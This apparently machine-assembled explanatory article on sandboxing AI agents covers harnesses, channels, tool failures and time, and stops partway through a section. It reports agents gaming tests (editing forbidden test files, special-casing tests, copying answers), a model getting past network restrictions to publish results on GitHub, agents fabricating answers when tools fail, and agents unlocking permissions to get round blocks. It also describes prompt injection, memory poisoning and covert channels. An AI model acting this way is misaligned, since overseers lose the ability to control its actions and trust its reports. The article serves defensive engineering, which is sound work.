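# Isolating AI agents from their inputs, memory and communication channels

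## What does it mean to isolate an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, reading input, choosing an action and seeing the result until it finishes the task or reaches a limit. Companies use agents to write and repair software, search the web and handle email. An agent learns about its present situation only from outside, through files, clock readings, saved notes, messages and network connections. A channel is any path by which information or influence enters or leaves an agent, and isolating an agent means removing or restricting one or more of its channels.

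Engineers usually isolate an AI agent with a sandbox, an enforced boundary that limits what a program can read, write, run and contact. A "regulatory sandbox", by contrast, is a legal scheme in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision.

### The agent loop

Suppose a developer maintains a billing program, and one of its tests has started to fail. The test checks a function that works out whether a customer's free trial has ended. The developer starts a coding agent in the project's folder and asks it to fix the problem.

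*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. The software around the model assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of tools, a description of the sandbox, the name of the current folder, any standing instructions the user has saved, and the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command. If it requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

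For the billing program, the loop might begin with saved instructions that include a note from an earlier session about how to start the tests. The model requests a test run, and the output shows that the function ends the trial a day early. The model then requests the source file and finds a comparison with today's date, so it requests a command that prints the date. The function relies on a date library, and the model has the software fetch the library's release notes from the web. The notes leave open whether a trial should include its final day, which is a business decision, so the agent asks the developer. After the reply, it edits the function and runs the tests again. The tests pass, a second agent reviews the change, and the first agent writes a closing message.

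The agent has now used every channel: files and command output (its observations), the clock, stored notes, messages from a person and from another agent, and the network. The prompt has also grown at each step. The context window, which is the text a model can read at once, is limited, so Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version when it passes a set length. Information needed in later sessions, such as the notes on how to start the tests, must be kept in persistent memory, which is stored outside the context window.

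Some agents start work without a request from anyone. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) studied assistants whose software waits for events, such as an incoming message or a scheduled trigger. The clock can therefore start these agents working, as well as give them information.

### The model and the harness

The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the prompt, runs the tools and returns their results. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a learned function from a context *c* to an output *y*, and assigns everything else to the harness, including what the model sees, which tools it may call and where its state is stored. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) summarizes this as Agent = Model + Harness.

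Pirch and colleagues write the loop as an algorithm. The harness keeps a list of messages *M*, which starts with the system prompt and the user's request. It computes *x* = LLM(*M*) and appends *x* to the list. If *x* is a tool call, the harness runs the tool and appends the result. The loop repeats until a stopping condition holds or the number of steps reaches a maximum. In a coding agent, the model turns text into more text, some of which describes actions. The harness performs or blocks those actions, and the model never opens a file or a connection itself.

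An agent's channels depend on the harness and the machine. The same model can have a web connection in one product and none in another. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) makes the related point that a harness update can fundamentally change a coding agent's behaviour even though the model stays the same.

The machine an agent runs on matters because the agent's tools can start other programs. If an engineer removes the web-search tool but leaves a command shell, the agent can still connect to the network by running a script. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by an agent can reach whatever files, credentials and network its environment provides. Anthropic therefore has the operating system enforce the limits on its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that these limits apply to the agent's commands and to every script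 or program those commands start.

A sandbox may not cover everything an agent uses. According to Bolin, the sandbox that Codex describes to the model covers only Codex's own shell tool, and tools that the user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. Claude Code's per-command sandbox has a similar gap, and Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* advises users who want one boundary around everything to run the whole program inside it. Most harnesses also need a connection to the servers where the model runs, so "no network access" usually means that the agent's commands cannot reach the network, while the harness still can.

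The kernel is the core of an operating system and handles every program's requests for files, memory and network access. A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of the system, and it shares the host's kernel. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, and hardware virtualization separates it from the host. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Grades the Agent?* that because containers share the host's kernel, their security depends on how engineers configure them. They consider microVMs the stronger mechanism.

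### Telling an agent not to use a channel

The developer could write "do not change the tests" in the prompt. This adds text to *M* and makes some outputs less likely, but the agent can still write to the test files.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often AI agents violate instructions in order to pass tests. It altered the tests in two sets of coding problems to contradict the written specification, told the agents to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, and counted every pass as a violation. On short problems, wording the instructions strictly brought OpenAI's GPT-5 from passing most of the impossible tasks to passing almost none. On larger repairs across many files, GPT-5 still passed about half of them under strict wording. The Claude models in the study got most of their passes on those repairs by editing the tests, which the prompt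 had forbidden.

The researchers then changed the agents' access to the tests. Hiding the tests brought violations close to zero, though the agents also did worse on the solvable versions of the tasks. Making the tests read-only, and undoing any edits before scoring, restored performance on the solvable versions and made editing useless, but some agents then wrote code that recognised the particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it. These were 2025 models on tasks built to be impossible, so the rates are weak evidence of how today's agents behave in daily work. The difference between the measures is more informative. A prohibition changed how often agents misused the channel, by an amount that varied with the model and the task, while hiding the tests removed nearly all the opportunity to misuse it.

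IT Brief reports that in a 2026 case outside any such experiment, OpenAI told a model to share its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the model got past network restrictions and posted them publicly on the code-hosting site GitHub. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's pre-deployment evaluations missed the new failures it saw in internal use, after which it suspended access. Both the instruction and a technical barrier failed. Enforcement has to work, and a flawed barrier may stop weaker models but let a more persistent one through.

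Several authors' definitions require controls that work without the model's cooperation. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, requires four elements: a loop, an interface to tools, management of the context, and at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience. Pirch and colleagues go further and treat the model as a completely untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a user who may have been deceived. In their analysis, security advice in an agent's instruction files is only guidance, which later text in the context can override. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* draws the same distinction between prompts and training, which shape what an agent tends to do, and the environment, which sets the hard limit on what it can reach.

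### Three reasons for isolation

People isolate agents to limit the damage they can do, to protect them from hostile input, and to make tests repeatable. These reasons overlap, but a sandbox built for one can be useless for another.

One reason to isolate an agent is to limit the damage it can do. Anthropic divides the sources of harm into misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model and attacks from outside, and a hard boundary works against all three. An agent that never holds the password to the payment system cannot leak it, whatever prompted the attempt. For the repair, this suggests giving the agent write access to the project folder only, no live credentials, and tightly limited egress (network traffic leaving the sandbox). File and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic notes that an agent with open network access could send out sensitive files, and that an agent with unrestricted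 access to the file system could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

None of this keeps hostile text away from the agent. Such text can lead to prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in its input as an instruction. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives the example of a user who asks Codex to fix a reported fault when the report contains hidden instructions. Suppose the release notes for the date library included a line telling agents to make free trials never expire. The agent is allowed to edit that function, so a boundary around the project folder would not prevent the sabotage. Protection against hostile input has to restrict what the agent reads or what it may do afterwards.

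Now suppose a laboratory uses the same repair as a test to compare two models. The trial function gives different answers on different days, so the laboratory must fix the date. It also needs identical starting files, no notes from earlier runs, and a web page that stays the same. Houlamy and colleagues use a fresh environment for each test, so that nothing left behind by one can affect the next. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) includes reproducibility among the purposes of a sandbox, because it lets engineers diagnose a failure and roll it back. The developer with a real fault, by contrast, wants the agent to have today's date, last week's notes and the current documentation.

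A valid test also has to keep the agent from reaching the answers, which is not necessary for limiting damage. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a software-repair test in which the agent could read the corrected code and the hidden tests inside its container. The agent copied the corrected code. It did not escape the container or cause any harm, but its score was worthless as a measure of skill.

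Whether to show an agent the tests also depends on the purpose. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) asked agents to build whole software projects from a written description. Scores rose substantially when the agents could see the full test suite, but stayed below 60%. An examiner who wants to know whether an agent can work from a description has reason to hide the tests. The developer of the billing program has no reason to hide the failing test, because it describes the fault better than anything else the agent will get.

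### What each channel carries

The table sets out the costs and benefits of cutting each channel completely.

| Channel | What it brings to the repair | What is lost when it is cut | What risk goes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files and command output | Source code, test results | The agent guesses at code it cannot read and cannot check its own fix | Exposure of secrets or test answers; hostile text in files; damage to files, if write access goes too |
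| Clock | Today's date, running times, scheduled starts | The agent cannot tell whether a trial has expired or a command has stalled, or begin work at a set hour | Results that vary with the date; actions that start with nobody present |
| Stored notes | How to start the tests, earlier decisions | Each session begins from nothing | Planted instructions that return in every session; carry-over between tests |
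| Messages from people | The request, the rule about the final day | Clarification, correction and approval | Harmful requests, including those an attacker has tricked a user into passing on |
| Messages from other agents | A review of the change | Division of labour, a second check | Hostile text that spreads from agent to agent; unwanted coordination |
| Network | Release notes, new packages, remote services | Current information and anything not already installed | Theft of data, download of malware, interference with outside systems |

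The risks from an agent's notes and from other agents are easy to underestimate because both channels look internal. Anthropic warns that an injected instruction that reaches stored memory loads again every time the agent starts. It also describes how one agent's report can make hostile text seem more credible, if the receiving agent trusts another agent's summary more than a raw web page.

The table covers only intentional channels. A covert channel is a path that carries information without being designed to. For example, a program with no network connection might send a signal by varying how heavily it loads the processor, and another program on the same machine could detect the pattern. Covert channels aren't listed in a sandbox's settings, so engineers can't turn them off there as they can the network.

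### Cutting, filtering, delaying and simulating

Cutting off access is the bluntest restriction, and engineers can choose when to apply it. OpenAI runs the cloud version of Codex in two phases. Setup scripts first use the internet to install the software that the task needs. The agent then takes over, with internet access off by default. With that default, the agent repairing the billing program would have the date library but could not look up its release notes.

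A filter lets only part of the traffic through. The usual form is an allowlist, which permits only the destinations or actions listed. Read-only access is also a filter, because the agent can read the file but not change it. A permitted destination may do more than the engineer had in mind. For example, a site that serves release notes may also accept uploads. Anthropic came to regard each allowlist entry as a grant of capability, because it opens every function the agent can reach at that address.

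Delaying holds a message or an action until some condition is met, most often a person's approval. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a network policy for the company's own use of Codex that combines delaying with filtering. The policy allows expected destinations, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The developer would see the request for the release notes before it left the machine. The information still arrives if the developer agrees, but the agent has to wait while someone reviews the request.

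Simulating a channel means replacing it with a substitute. Under the same OpenAI policy, web pages come from the company's cache, so the agent reads a stored copy instead of the live site. A laboratory can also set a false date or supply an imitation payment service that moves no money. Anthropic recommends trying an unfamiliar remote tool on fake data first, where a malicious tool can do little harm. Simulating a channel keeps the agent more useful than cutting it does, and it suits repeatable tests especially well. But a capable model may notice that a substitute differs from the real thing, for example when the date contradicts the files or the payment service has no customers. Such clues can produce evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, and the model may then behave differently from how it would in real use.

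## What happens when an agent cannot observe its surroundings?

The agent that repaired the billing program saw only the files it opened, the output of its commands and the release notes it fetched, and it had to infer the rest. This is called partial observability, which means that an agent's observations do not fully determine the state of its surroundings. Every agent outside a toy problem works this way, so cutting off observations makes an existing difficulty worse. How much worse depends a good deal on whether the agent notices that something is missing.

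### Belief, feedback and drift

The standard mathematical model is the partially observable Markov decision process. The surroundings are in some state *s*. When the agent takes an action *a*, the state becomes *s′* with probability *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), and the agent receives an observation *o* with probability *O*(*o* | *s′*, *a*). It never receives the state itself. An ideal agent therefore keeps a belief state *b*, which assigns a probability to every possible state, and updates it after each step:

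*b′*(*s′*) ∝ *O*(*o* | *s′*, *a*) × Σ *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*), summed over all *s*

The sum gives the probability of each new state before the agent looks, and the factor in front adjusts it to fit the observation. Suppose a robot tries to open a drawer, which works nine times in ten. Before looking, the robot puts the probability that the drawer is open at 90%. A camera that is right 95% of the time then shows the drawer closed. That probability falls to 0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95), or 32%, so the robot should try again. Without the camera, it stays at 90%, and one time in ten the robot tries to reach into a closed drawer.

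Acting with feedback, which engineers call closed-loop control, lets an agent correct an error after making it. Acting without feedback, or open-loop control, works only if the plan was right and nothing disrupts it. A language model doesn't compute *b* explicitly, but its prompt contains the message history from which one could compute *b*. If an observation is missing from that history, the model may fill the gap with whatever its training makes likely.

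Small errors accumulate without feedback. For example, a robot might estimate its position along a corridor by counting its steps. If each step adds an independent error of typically 1 cm, some errors cancel, and the total grows with the square root of the number of steps. After 10,000 steps the typical error is √10,000 × 1 cm, or 1 m. If each step also has a constant bias of 0.1 cm, the biases add up without cancelling, and after 10,000 steps they alone put the estimate off by 10 m. The two contributions are equal after 100 steps, and the bias is larger from then on.

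An exact position fix every 100 steps resets both the random error and the error from bias. Just before each fix, the random error is typically 10 cm and the error from bias is also 10 cm, which combine to about 14 cm however long the journey is. A coding agent can drift in a similar way. If it misunderstands what a function returns, it carries the mistake into every later edit until a test run reveals it.

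### Navigating without vision

Some agents can navigate well without sight. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained simulated agents without cameras to reach a given point in houses that were new to them. The agents received only the goal's coordinates and a reading of their own movement, which gave their position and heading relative to the start. They reached the goal in 95.1% of trials, about as often as an earlier agent with a depth camera (94.0%). But they took longer routes, and scored 62.9% on a measure that combines success with path efficiency, compared with 83.0% for the agent with the camera.

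The agents compensated by using memory. When the researchers limited an agent to its current observation, success fell to nearly zero, and performance improved with longer memory, up to about a thousand steps. The agents learned to follow walls. Although the agents had no collision sensor, the researchers could tell from an agent's internal state, with 98% accuracy, whether its last move had hit something. They also reconstructed rough floor plans from the memory, including fair guesses about places the agent had never visited. The agents had learned something like a belief state.

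These agents were less cut off than "blind" suggests. They received a position reading at every step, and the experiments did not study noise in their movements, so the result does not show how they would cope with the drift calculated above. They had also trained entirely without sight, under the same conditions as the test.

### Losing a sensor partway through a task

A robot whose camera fails in the middle of a job faces a harder problem, because its training usually relied on a working camera. *Reinforcement Learning-Guided Retrieval with Soft Fusion for Robust Multimodal Imitation Learning* (2026) lists the common causes: hardware faults, objects or the robot's own body blocking the view, and a degraded signal.

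In *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how losing camera input affects π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They ran each model on 900 simulated kitchen scenes. Wherever a model succeeded, they replayed the scene and removed one or more cameras after 30, 45 or 60% of the time it had needed. On tasks that involved picking up an object and putting it elsewhere, GR00T still succeeded in about 16% of the replays when it lost the wrist camera at the 30% mark, and π0.5 succeeded in 6%. When they lost all vision at that point, neither model succeeded in any.

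The main remedy is to train the agent with some sensors missing. In 2017, *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* proposed Sensor Dropout, which switches off whole sensors at random during training so that the policy (the learned rule that picks the actions) learns to use several. It also gives the policy an extra input that records which sensors are off. Jiang and colleagues' method similarly removes camera views for part of an episode during training and marks them as unavailable. In use, it can also replace a lost view with a predicted one if the prediction passes certain checks.

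With this method, GR00T kept 42% of its pick-and-place successes after early loss of the wrist camera, 62% after early loss of the wider views, and 5% after early loss of all vision. Predicted views helped most when another camera still worked, and didn't help when none did. The benefit was less consistent for π0.5, whose pick-and-place results got slightly worse after early loss of the wrist camera. With every camera working, the method raised GR00T's success from 45.0% to 54.4% of scenes, but a control model given the same amount of extra training with no missing views reached 53.2%. Training with missing views therefore didn't reduce success when all cameras worked, and probably raised it little.

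Which senses engineers drop during training also matters. In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) tested a physical two-armed robot on six tasks and blanked its vision at random for about a tenth of its planning steps. Successes fell from 14 out of 30 to 2 out of 30. The researchers then estimated during training which sense the policy depended on most, and dropped mainly that one. The retrained robot succeeded 15 times out of 30 despite the interruptions. Dropping senses at random during training produced a policy that failed many tasks even with its vision intact. Thirty trials is a small sample, but a fall from 14 successes to 2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

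The software around the policy marked the failed camera's view as missing or removed it from the input, so none of these robots had to detect the failure itself. The untrained policies had no useful response to the missing view.

### Questions about images that never arrived

Language models that accept images often describe images they were not given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images without supplying them. The questions covered 20 subjects, from medicine to everyday scenes. All the models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. With the extra instructions that are common in evaluations, most did so 90 to 100% of the time.

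A model can invent alarming diagnoses when a medical image is missing. Researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. Its answers leaned heavily towards disease, including heart attacks and skin cancer. A user whose image had failed to upload would see nothing in such an answer to suggest the failure.

Such answers can also score well. Across six widely used tests, four leading models kept on average 70 to 80% of their accuracy with the images removed, because the wording of a question often gives away the answer. When the researchers told a model that there was no image and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell. The models therefore respond to being told that an image is missing, but they can't reliably detect its absence themselves.

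*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) attributes the habit of answering without evidence to training, which normally includes no examples of how to respond when the evidence is missing. The paper proposes adding examples with blank or unrelated images and training the model to decline to answer them.

### When a tool call fails

A software agent observes the world mainly through tool replies, such as the text of a file, rows from a database, or a list of search results. A tool call can fail openly, with an error message, or quietly, with a reply that looks normal.

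Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, built a small working environment with real files, databases and a local web server. They gave four agents 30 multi-step tasks and made a chosen tool call go wrong in one of nine ways, but always left another route to the right answer. Across 2,100 runs, the agents answered correctly 19% to 68% of the time, depending on the model. In 6% to 26% of runs, the agent presented a wrong or unsupported answer as fact, which the researchers count as fabrication. In the remaining runs, the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result, which they call honest failure.

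The kind of fault mattered more than the model. The table gives the results for five of the nine faults, pooled over the four agents.

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete data that looks complete | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Garbled output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

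In one run, a file read returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, but the correct total was $48,750. Agents mostly did not make a second attempt before inventing an answer. In 91% of runs where data came back incomplete or garbled, they repeated the call at most once. Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated an answer in only 7% of runs.

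Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured noticing a fault separately from recovering from it. He ran six models on 24 tasks, such as booking travel and managing files, and introduced at most one fault per run. The agents' next message treated the tool's result as a problem in 91.3% of runs where the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of runs where it returned a wrong value in the right format. The 58.8% overstates how well they detected wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the call had worked.

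The wrong values had little effect on the final state of the files and bookings. After such a fault, 60.4% of runs ended in the same state as a fault-free run, close to the 63.3% rate at which two fault-free runs matched each other. But Kraishan changed only what the agent read and left the underlying records correct. The error would appear in the agent's report to the user, which his recovery measure did not cover.

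Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, so the rates may have improved. Among the models they did test, greater capability did not reliably protect against failure. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 got nearly as many answers right as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo and Owotogbe, 2026) compared two sizes of the same open model under mostly permanent faults. Average task scores fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model kept no greater share of its normal score than the smaller one.

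### How failures add up over a long task

Suppose a task needs 50 tool calls, each of which independently succeeds 99% of the time. All 50 succeed with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%. If the harness allows one retry per call, and the retry is also independent, a call fails only when both attempts do, which has probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The whole task then succeeds with probability 0.9999⁵⁰, or 99.5%.

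Retrying helps this much only if the second attempt fails independently of the first. Let *r* be the probability that a retry fails, given that the first attempt failed. The task then succeeds with probability (1 − 0.01*r*)⁵⁰. If *r* is 0.01, this gives the 99.5% above. If half of all retries fail, it drops to 77.8%, and if every retry fails, it returns to 60.5%. An expired password or a sandbox rule that blocks the address will make the retry fail too. In Kaynar and colleagues' environment, six of the nine faults were permanent in this way.

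Failures can also cluster across different calls, which changes the share of runs that finish without retries. If the 1% comes from rare outages that ruin one whole run in a hundred, the other 99% finish without retries, and retrying during an outage doesn't save the ruined run. Average availability is 99% whether or not failures cluster this way, so an engineer can't use that number alone to predict how often long tasks will fail or whether retries will help.

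The sum also leaves out replies that arrive on time but are wrong. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) recorded agents' tool calls and replayed them with faults added, so they could test each remedy against the same failure. For the weakest of five agents, retries raised success on some timeout faults from 30% to 100%. When the fault was stale data, such as a week-old value, success stayed at three or four cases in ten whichever remedy they used. A retry needs an error to trigger it, and asking again for a stale value usually returns the same value. Retrying an action also carries a risk. If a payment went through and only the confirmation was lost, a second attempt pays twice.

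### The same model with and without the web

Users switch web search on or off more often than any other observation channel, so models can be compared directly with and without it. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) gives results from August 2026 for four models on two sets of factual questions. The first set had 783 questions whose answers dated from before the models' training ended, so the models could have learned them. The answers to the 288 questions in the second set had changed since then.

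| Model | Older facts, no search | Older facts, search allowed | Changed facts, search allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 68.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 66.2% |

Search helped every model on the older facts, and it helped the weaker models most. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched on 681 of the older questions. It corrected 295 answers that it had got wrong without search, but it got 33 questions wrong that it had answered correctly without search.

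The models did not run a search on between 6% and 12.5% of the questions about changed facts, and they got all of those wrong. When they searched and still failed, the usual cause was a badly worded query or poor sources. Kale also tried a simple program that ran a Google search for every question and gave the model a summary of the top two results. With it, the same models got 85% to 91% right. The information was therefore available, and part of the shortfall in the table came from how the models and their built-in tools searched.

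He also reports that search made the models overconfident, but overconfidence can't fully explain his figures unless he measured confidence on a different set of answers. GPT-5 with search was right 90.7% of the time, so it could overstate its accuracy by at most 9.3 percentage points on average, yet the reported average gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 17 points.

GPT-5's developer, OpenAI, also measured lower accuracy when the model could not browse the web. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* gives false-claim rates of 1.1%, 1.4% and 3.7% for the reasoning version of GPT-5 on three tests of factual writing. Its *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* gives rates of 0.7%, 0.8% and 1.0% on the same tests.

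Without web access, models can rarely answer questions about obscure documents, and even with it they get most of them wrong. On the business questions in *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), GPT-5.4 got less than 1% right from the question alone and 11.3% with web search. Models that had both web search and the right pages scored between 36% and 57%.

Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, gave five small or older models 200 multiple-choice questions about two days of news in November 2025. The questions plainly required web access, and each included the option of saying there was not enough information. Without search, the models chose that option for 43 to 77% of the news questions, but for at most 0.5% of the general-knowledge questions mixed in with them. This is much better than how models behave when images are missing, though the comparison isn't quite fair,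 because the models could see in every question that abstaining was an option.

Agents with a search tool did not always use it. With search available, GPT-5 mini's accuracy on the news questions rose from 37% to 83%, while Mistral Small's rose only from 39% to 42%. Mistral Small searched on 39 questions, about a fifth of the total, and answered 38 of them correctly. It often abstained instead of searching. But its prompt discouraged unnecessary searches, and GPT-5 mini's prompt omitted this instruction by mistake, so the gap between the two products is weak evidence about the models themselves.

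### When more input makes answers worse

In decision theory, a free observation can never lower an ideal agent's expected result, since the agent could ignore it. Language models are not ideal in this sense, and there is good evidence that some input worsens their results.

Kaynar and colleagues ran the cleanest test, keeping the task and the point of failure the same and varying only what the tool returned. When it returned misleading partial data, the agents got 42.0% of answers right and fabricated 35.2%. When it returned a valid but empty result, they got 55.6% right and fabricated 19.8%. When it refused outright, they got 60.5% right and fabricated 16.0%. The agents did best with the least data because refusals led them to look elsewhere.

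Web search can do harm in a similar way. In a preliminary experiment, *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) had four models estimate quantities from datasets on pay, health and personality. Models with search beat the same models without it on only 39.8% of questions. Claude Sonnet's median error more than doubled. GPT-5.2, the weakest of the four without search, seemed to improve, but the gain was not statistically reliable. The test used just 25 questions per dataset. It also asked for estimates, whereas Kale's asked factual questions. A factual question usually has a page that answers it, but an estimate may not, and a vivid but unrepresentative figure can mislead a model that would otherwise have made a sound guess.

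Extra sources can also keep a model from using the right one. *PaperAsk* (2025) asked models to check claims against particular scientific papers. Models failed 1 to 3% of the time when they received the full text, and 12 to 18% of the time when they received links to the same papers through web interfaces. The web tools often fetched several times as many sources as the user had named. The two set-ups differed in other ways, including how much of each paper the model read, so the extra sources are only part of the explanation.

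Nobody planted this material to deceive, but an attacker who can choose what an agent reads will look for the most harmful input.

### Remedies

Since agents handle visible failures better than silent ones, the simplest remedy is to make failures visible. A sandbox that blocks a file should return an explicit refusal, and a filter that removes part of a reply should mark the omission. Current tools do this unevenly. An audit cited in *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) examined servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models. Their structured error fields flagged 18 of 21 deliberately caused failures, but never included the cause or how to fix it. An agent that learns only that a call failed cannot tell whether to retry, try another source or stop.

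Stale data produces no error, so each value needs a freshness label that records its source and when it arrived. The label helps only if the agent knows the current time and how quickly such values change.

Telling an agent to be careful helps less. Kraishan added an instruction to check every tool result, but detection did not measurably change. Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to invent a value they had not obtained from a tool. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% of runs overall, but when data was incomplete it stayed about the same (38% before, 40% after) because the agents had not noticed that anything was missing.

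Writing out some reasoning seems to help agents, but using a reasoning model doesn't guarantee that they will notice faults. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. However, Kraishan found that reasoning models noticed faults less often than ordinary models from the same family, by 9.3 percentage points. His measure relied on what the agent wrote in its next message, so it may have missed problems that a model noticed but didn't mention.

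Cross-checks work better when they don't depend on a model's judgment. Kaynar and colleagues first used a second model to judge whether an answer was fabricated, and it rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones. They then used ordinary code to check whether the figures in an answer appeared in any tool reply and whether totals added up, while the second model checked for other problems. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs, and fabrication fell to 10.8%. With incomplete data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. A total calculated from half the rows still matches those rows, so a useful check needs independent information, such as a separate count of the table's rows.

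A model should abstain when it cannot check its answer, but models differ widely in how readily they do so. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reports that GPT-5.5 correctly answered 57% of the questions on a test of factual recall, the highest score of any model. Of the questions it did not get right, it gave a wrong answer to 86%, which means it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and refused to answer about 6%. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a wrong answer to 36% of the questions it did not get right. However, more caution also reduces correct answers. Kaynar and colleagues' checks cut Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrications by 6.9 percentage points but also lowered its correct answers by 5.7 points.

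An agent that can't continue safely also needs a safe way to stop. When a predicted camera view fails its checks, Jiang and colleagues' robots stop using it and continue with the view marked as missing. For the billing repair, a safe fallback would be to leave the code as it was and report which file or page the agent couldn't read.

The fallback should also stop the agent from removing the obstacle without authorization. Kaynar and colleagues normally prevented agents from changing the permissions on a locked file. When they lifted that restriction, DeepSeek-V4 answered 81.9% of the affected tasks correctly, up from 9.7%. They had locked the files to simulate a fault, so unlocking them counted as a recovery. If an engineer had locked the files to restrict access, the agent would have received the same error message, but unlocking them would have breached the sandbox's rules.

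## What happens when an agent has no clock?

An agent needs today's date to determine that a price is a week old, and the model has no internal clock to supply it. A language model reads and writes tokens, short fragments of text that carry no record of when they arrived. Any information about time has to come from dates in files and logs or from the harness, which can write timestamps into the prompt or offer a tool that reads the clock.

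Knowing the date, judging how much time has passed and controlling how long to work are separate abilities. A date at the top of the prompt does not show how long the last command took. An agent with an accurate clock may still stop after ten minutes when the user asked for an hour.

### Why waiting leaves no trace

*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai et al., 2025) describes a model in a conversation as alternating between an active state, in which it reads its input and generates a reply, and a standby state, in which it waits for input and computes nothing. When the user replies, the harness calls the model with the list of messages *M*. Unless the harness adds the time, *M* is the same whether the user answered after ten seconds or ten days, so the model's next step is the same too.

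While it generates text, a model could in principle estimate time from the amount it has written. Wang and colleagues express this as:

*T*(clock) = *T*(tokens) × *V*

Here *T*(tokens) is the number of tokens and *V* is the number of seconds each one takes. The model has no access to *V*. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-centre processor, 8 seconds through a remote service and 20 seconds on a home computer. For text from a user, *V* is not even roughly constant, because someone can paste a long document in a second or spend an hour on one sentence.

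### Estimating durations

Models can use the length of a text to judge how long it took to write. Wang and colleagues showed six open models 300 pairs of chatbot answers, told them that the same system had produced both at a constant speed, and asked which had taken longer. The models were right 67% to 92% of the time. The researchers then added timestamps showing that the longer answer had taken less time. Two models trained to reason at length before answering got 98% and 99% of these right, but two small models got only 48% and 27%. The experiment shows that the stronger models could read timestamps correctly even when they conflicted with text length, but it doesn't show that any of the models can sense time.

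The same models wrote less when a user claimed to be in a hurry. Their answers were about 11% shorter on average for easy questions and 5.5% shorter for hard science questions, with no consistent loss of accuracy. The models may simply associate "quick" with "brief", a connection that Wang and colleagues also discuss.

Garikaparthi asked GPT-5, GPT-4o and two small open models to predict how long each of 68 short tasks would take them, and then had them do the tasks. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual duration and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. The open models underestimated, with median estimates of 78% and 55% of the actual duration. Estimates made after the work were no more reliable. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8, but in longer jobs with tools it estimated 30 seconds for work that had taken ten minutes.

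GPT-5 may have judged duration by apparent difficulty. On 11 pairs of tasks in which the one labelled harder was faster, it picked the slower task only twice. Random guessing would do that badly about 3% of the time, and the other three models scored close to chance, so the evidence is suggestive but weak.

### Deciding whether old information still holds

An agent that ignores the passage of time may repeat an old answer after the facts have changed, or look something up again when it cannot have changed. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) introduces TicToc, a dataset for measuring both errors. It contains 1,864 conversations in 76 settings, such as airline baggage rules and live stock prices. In each conversation, the agent looks something up, and the user then asks a question that depends on the result.

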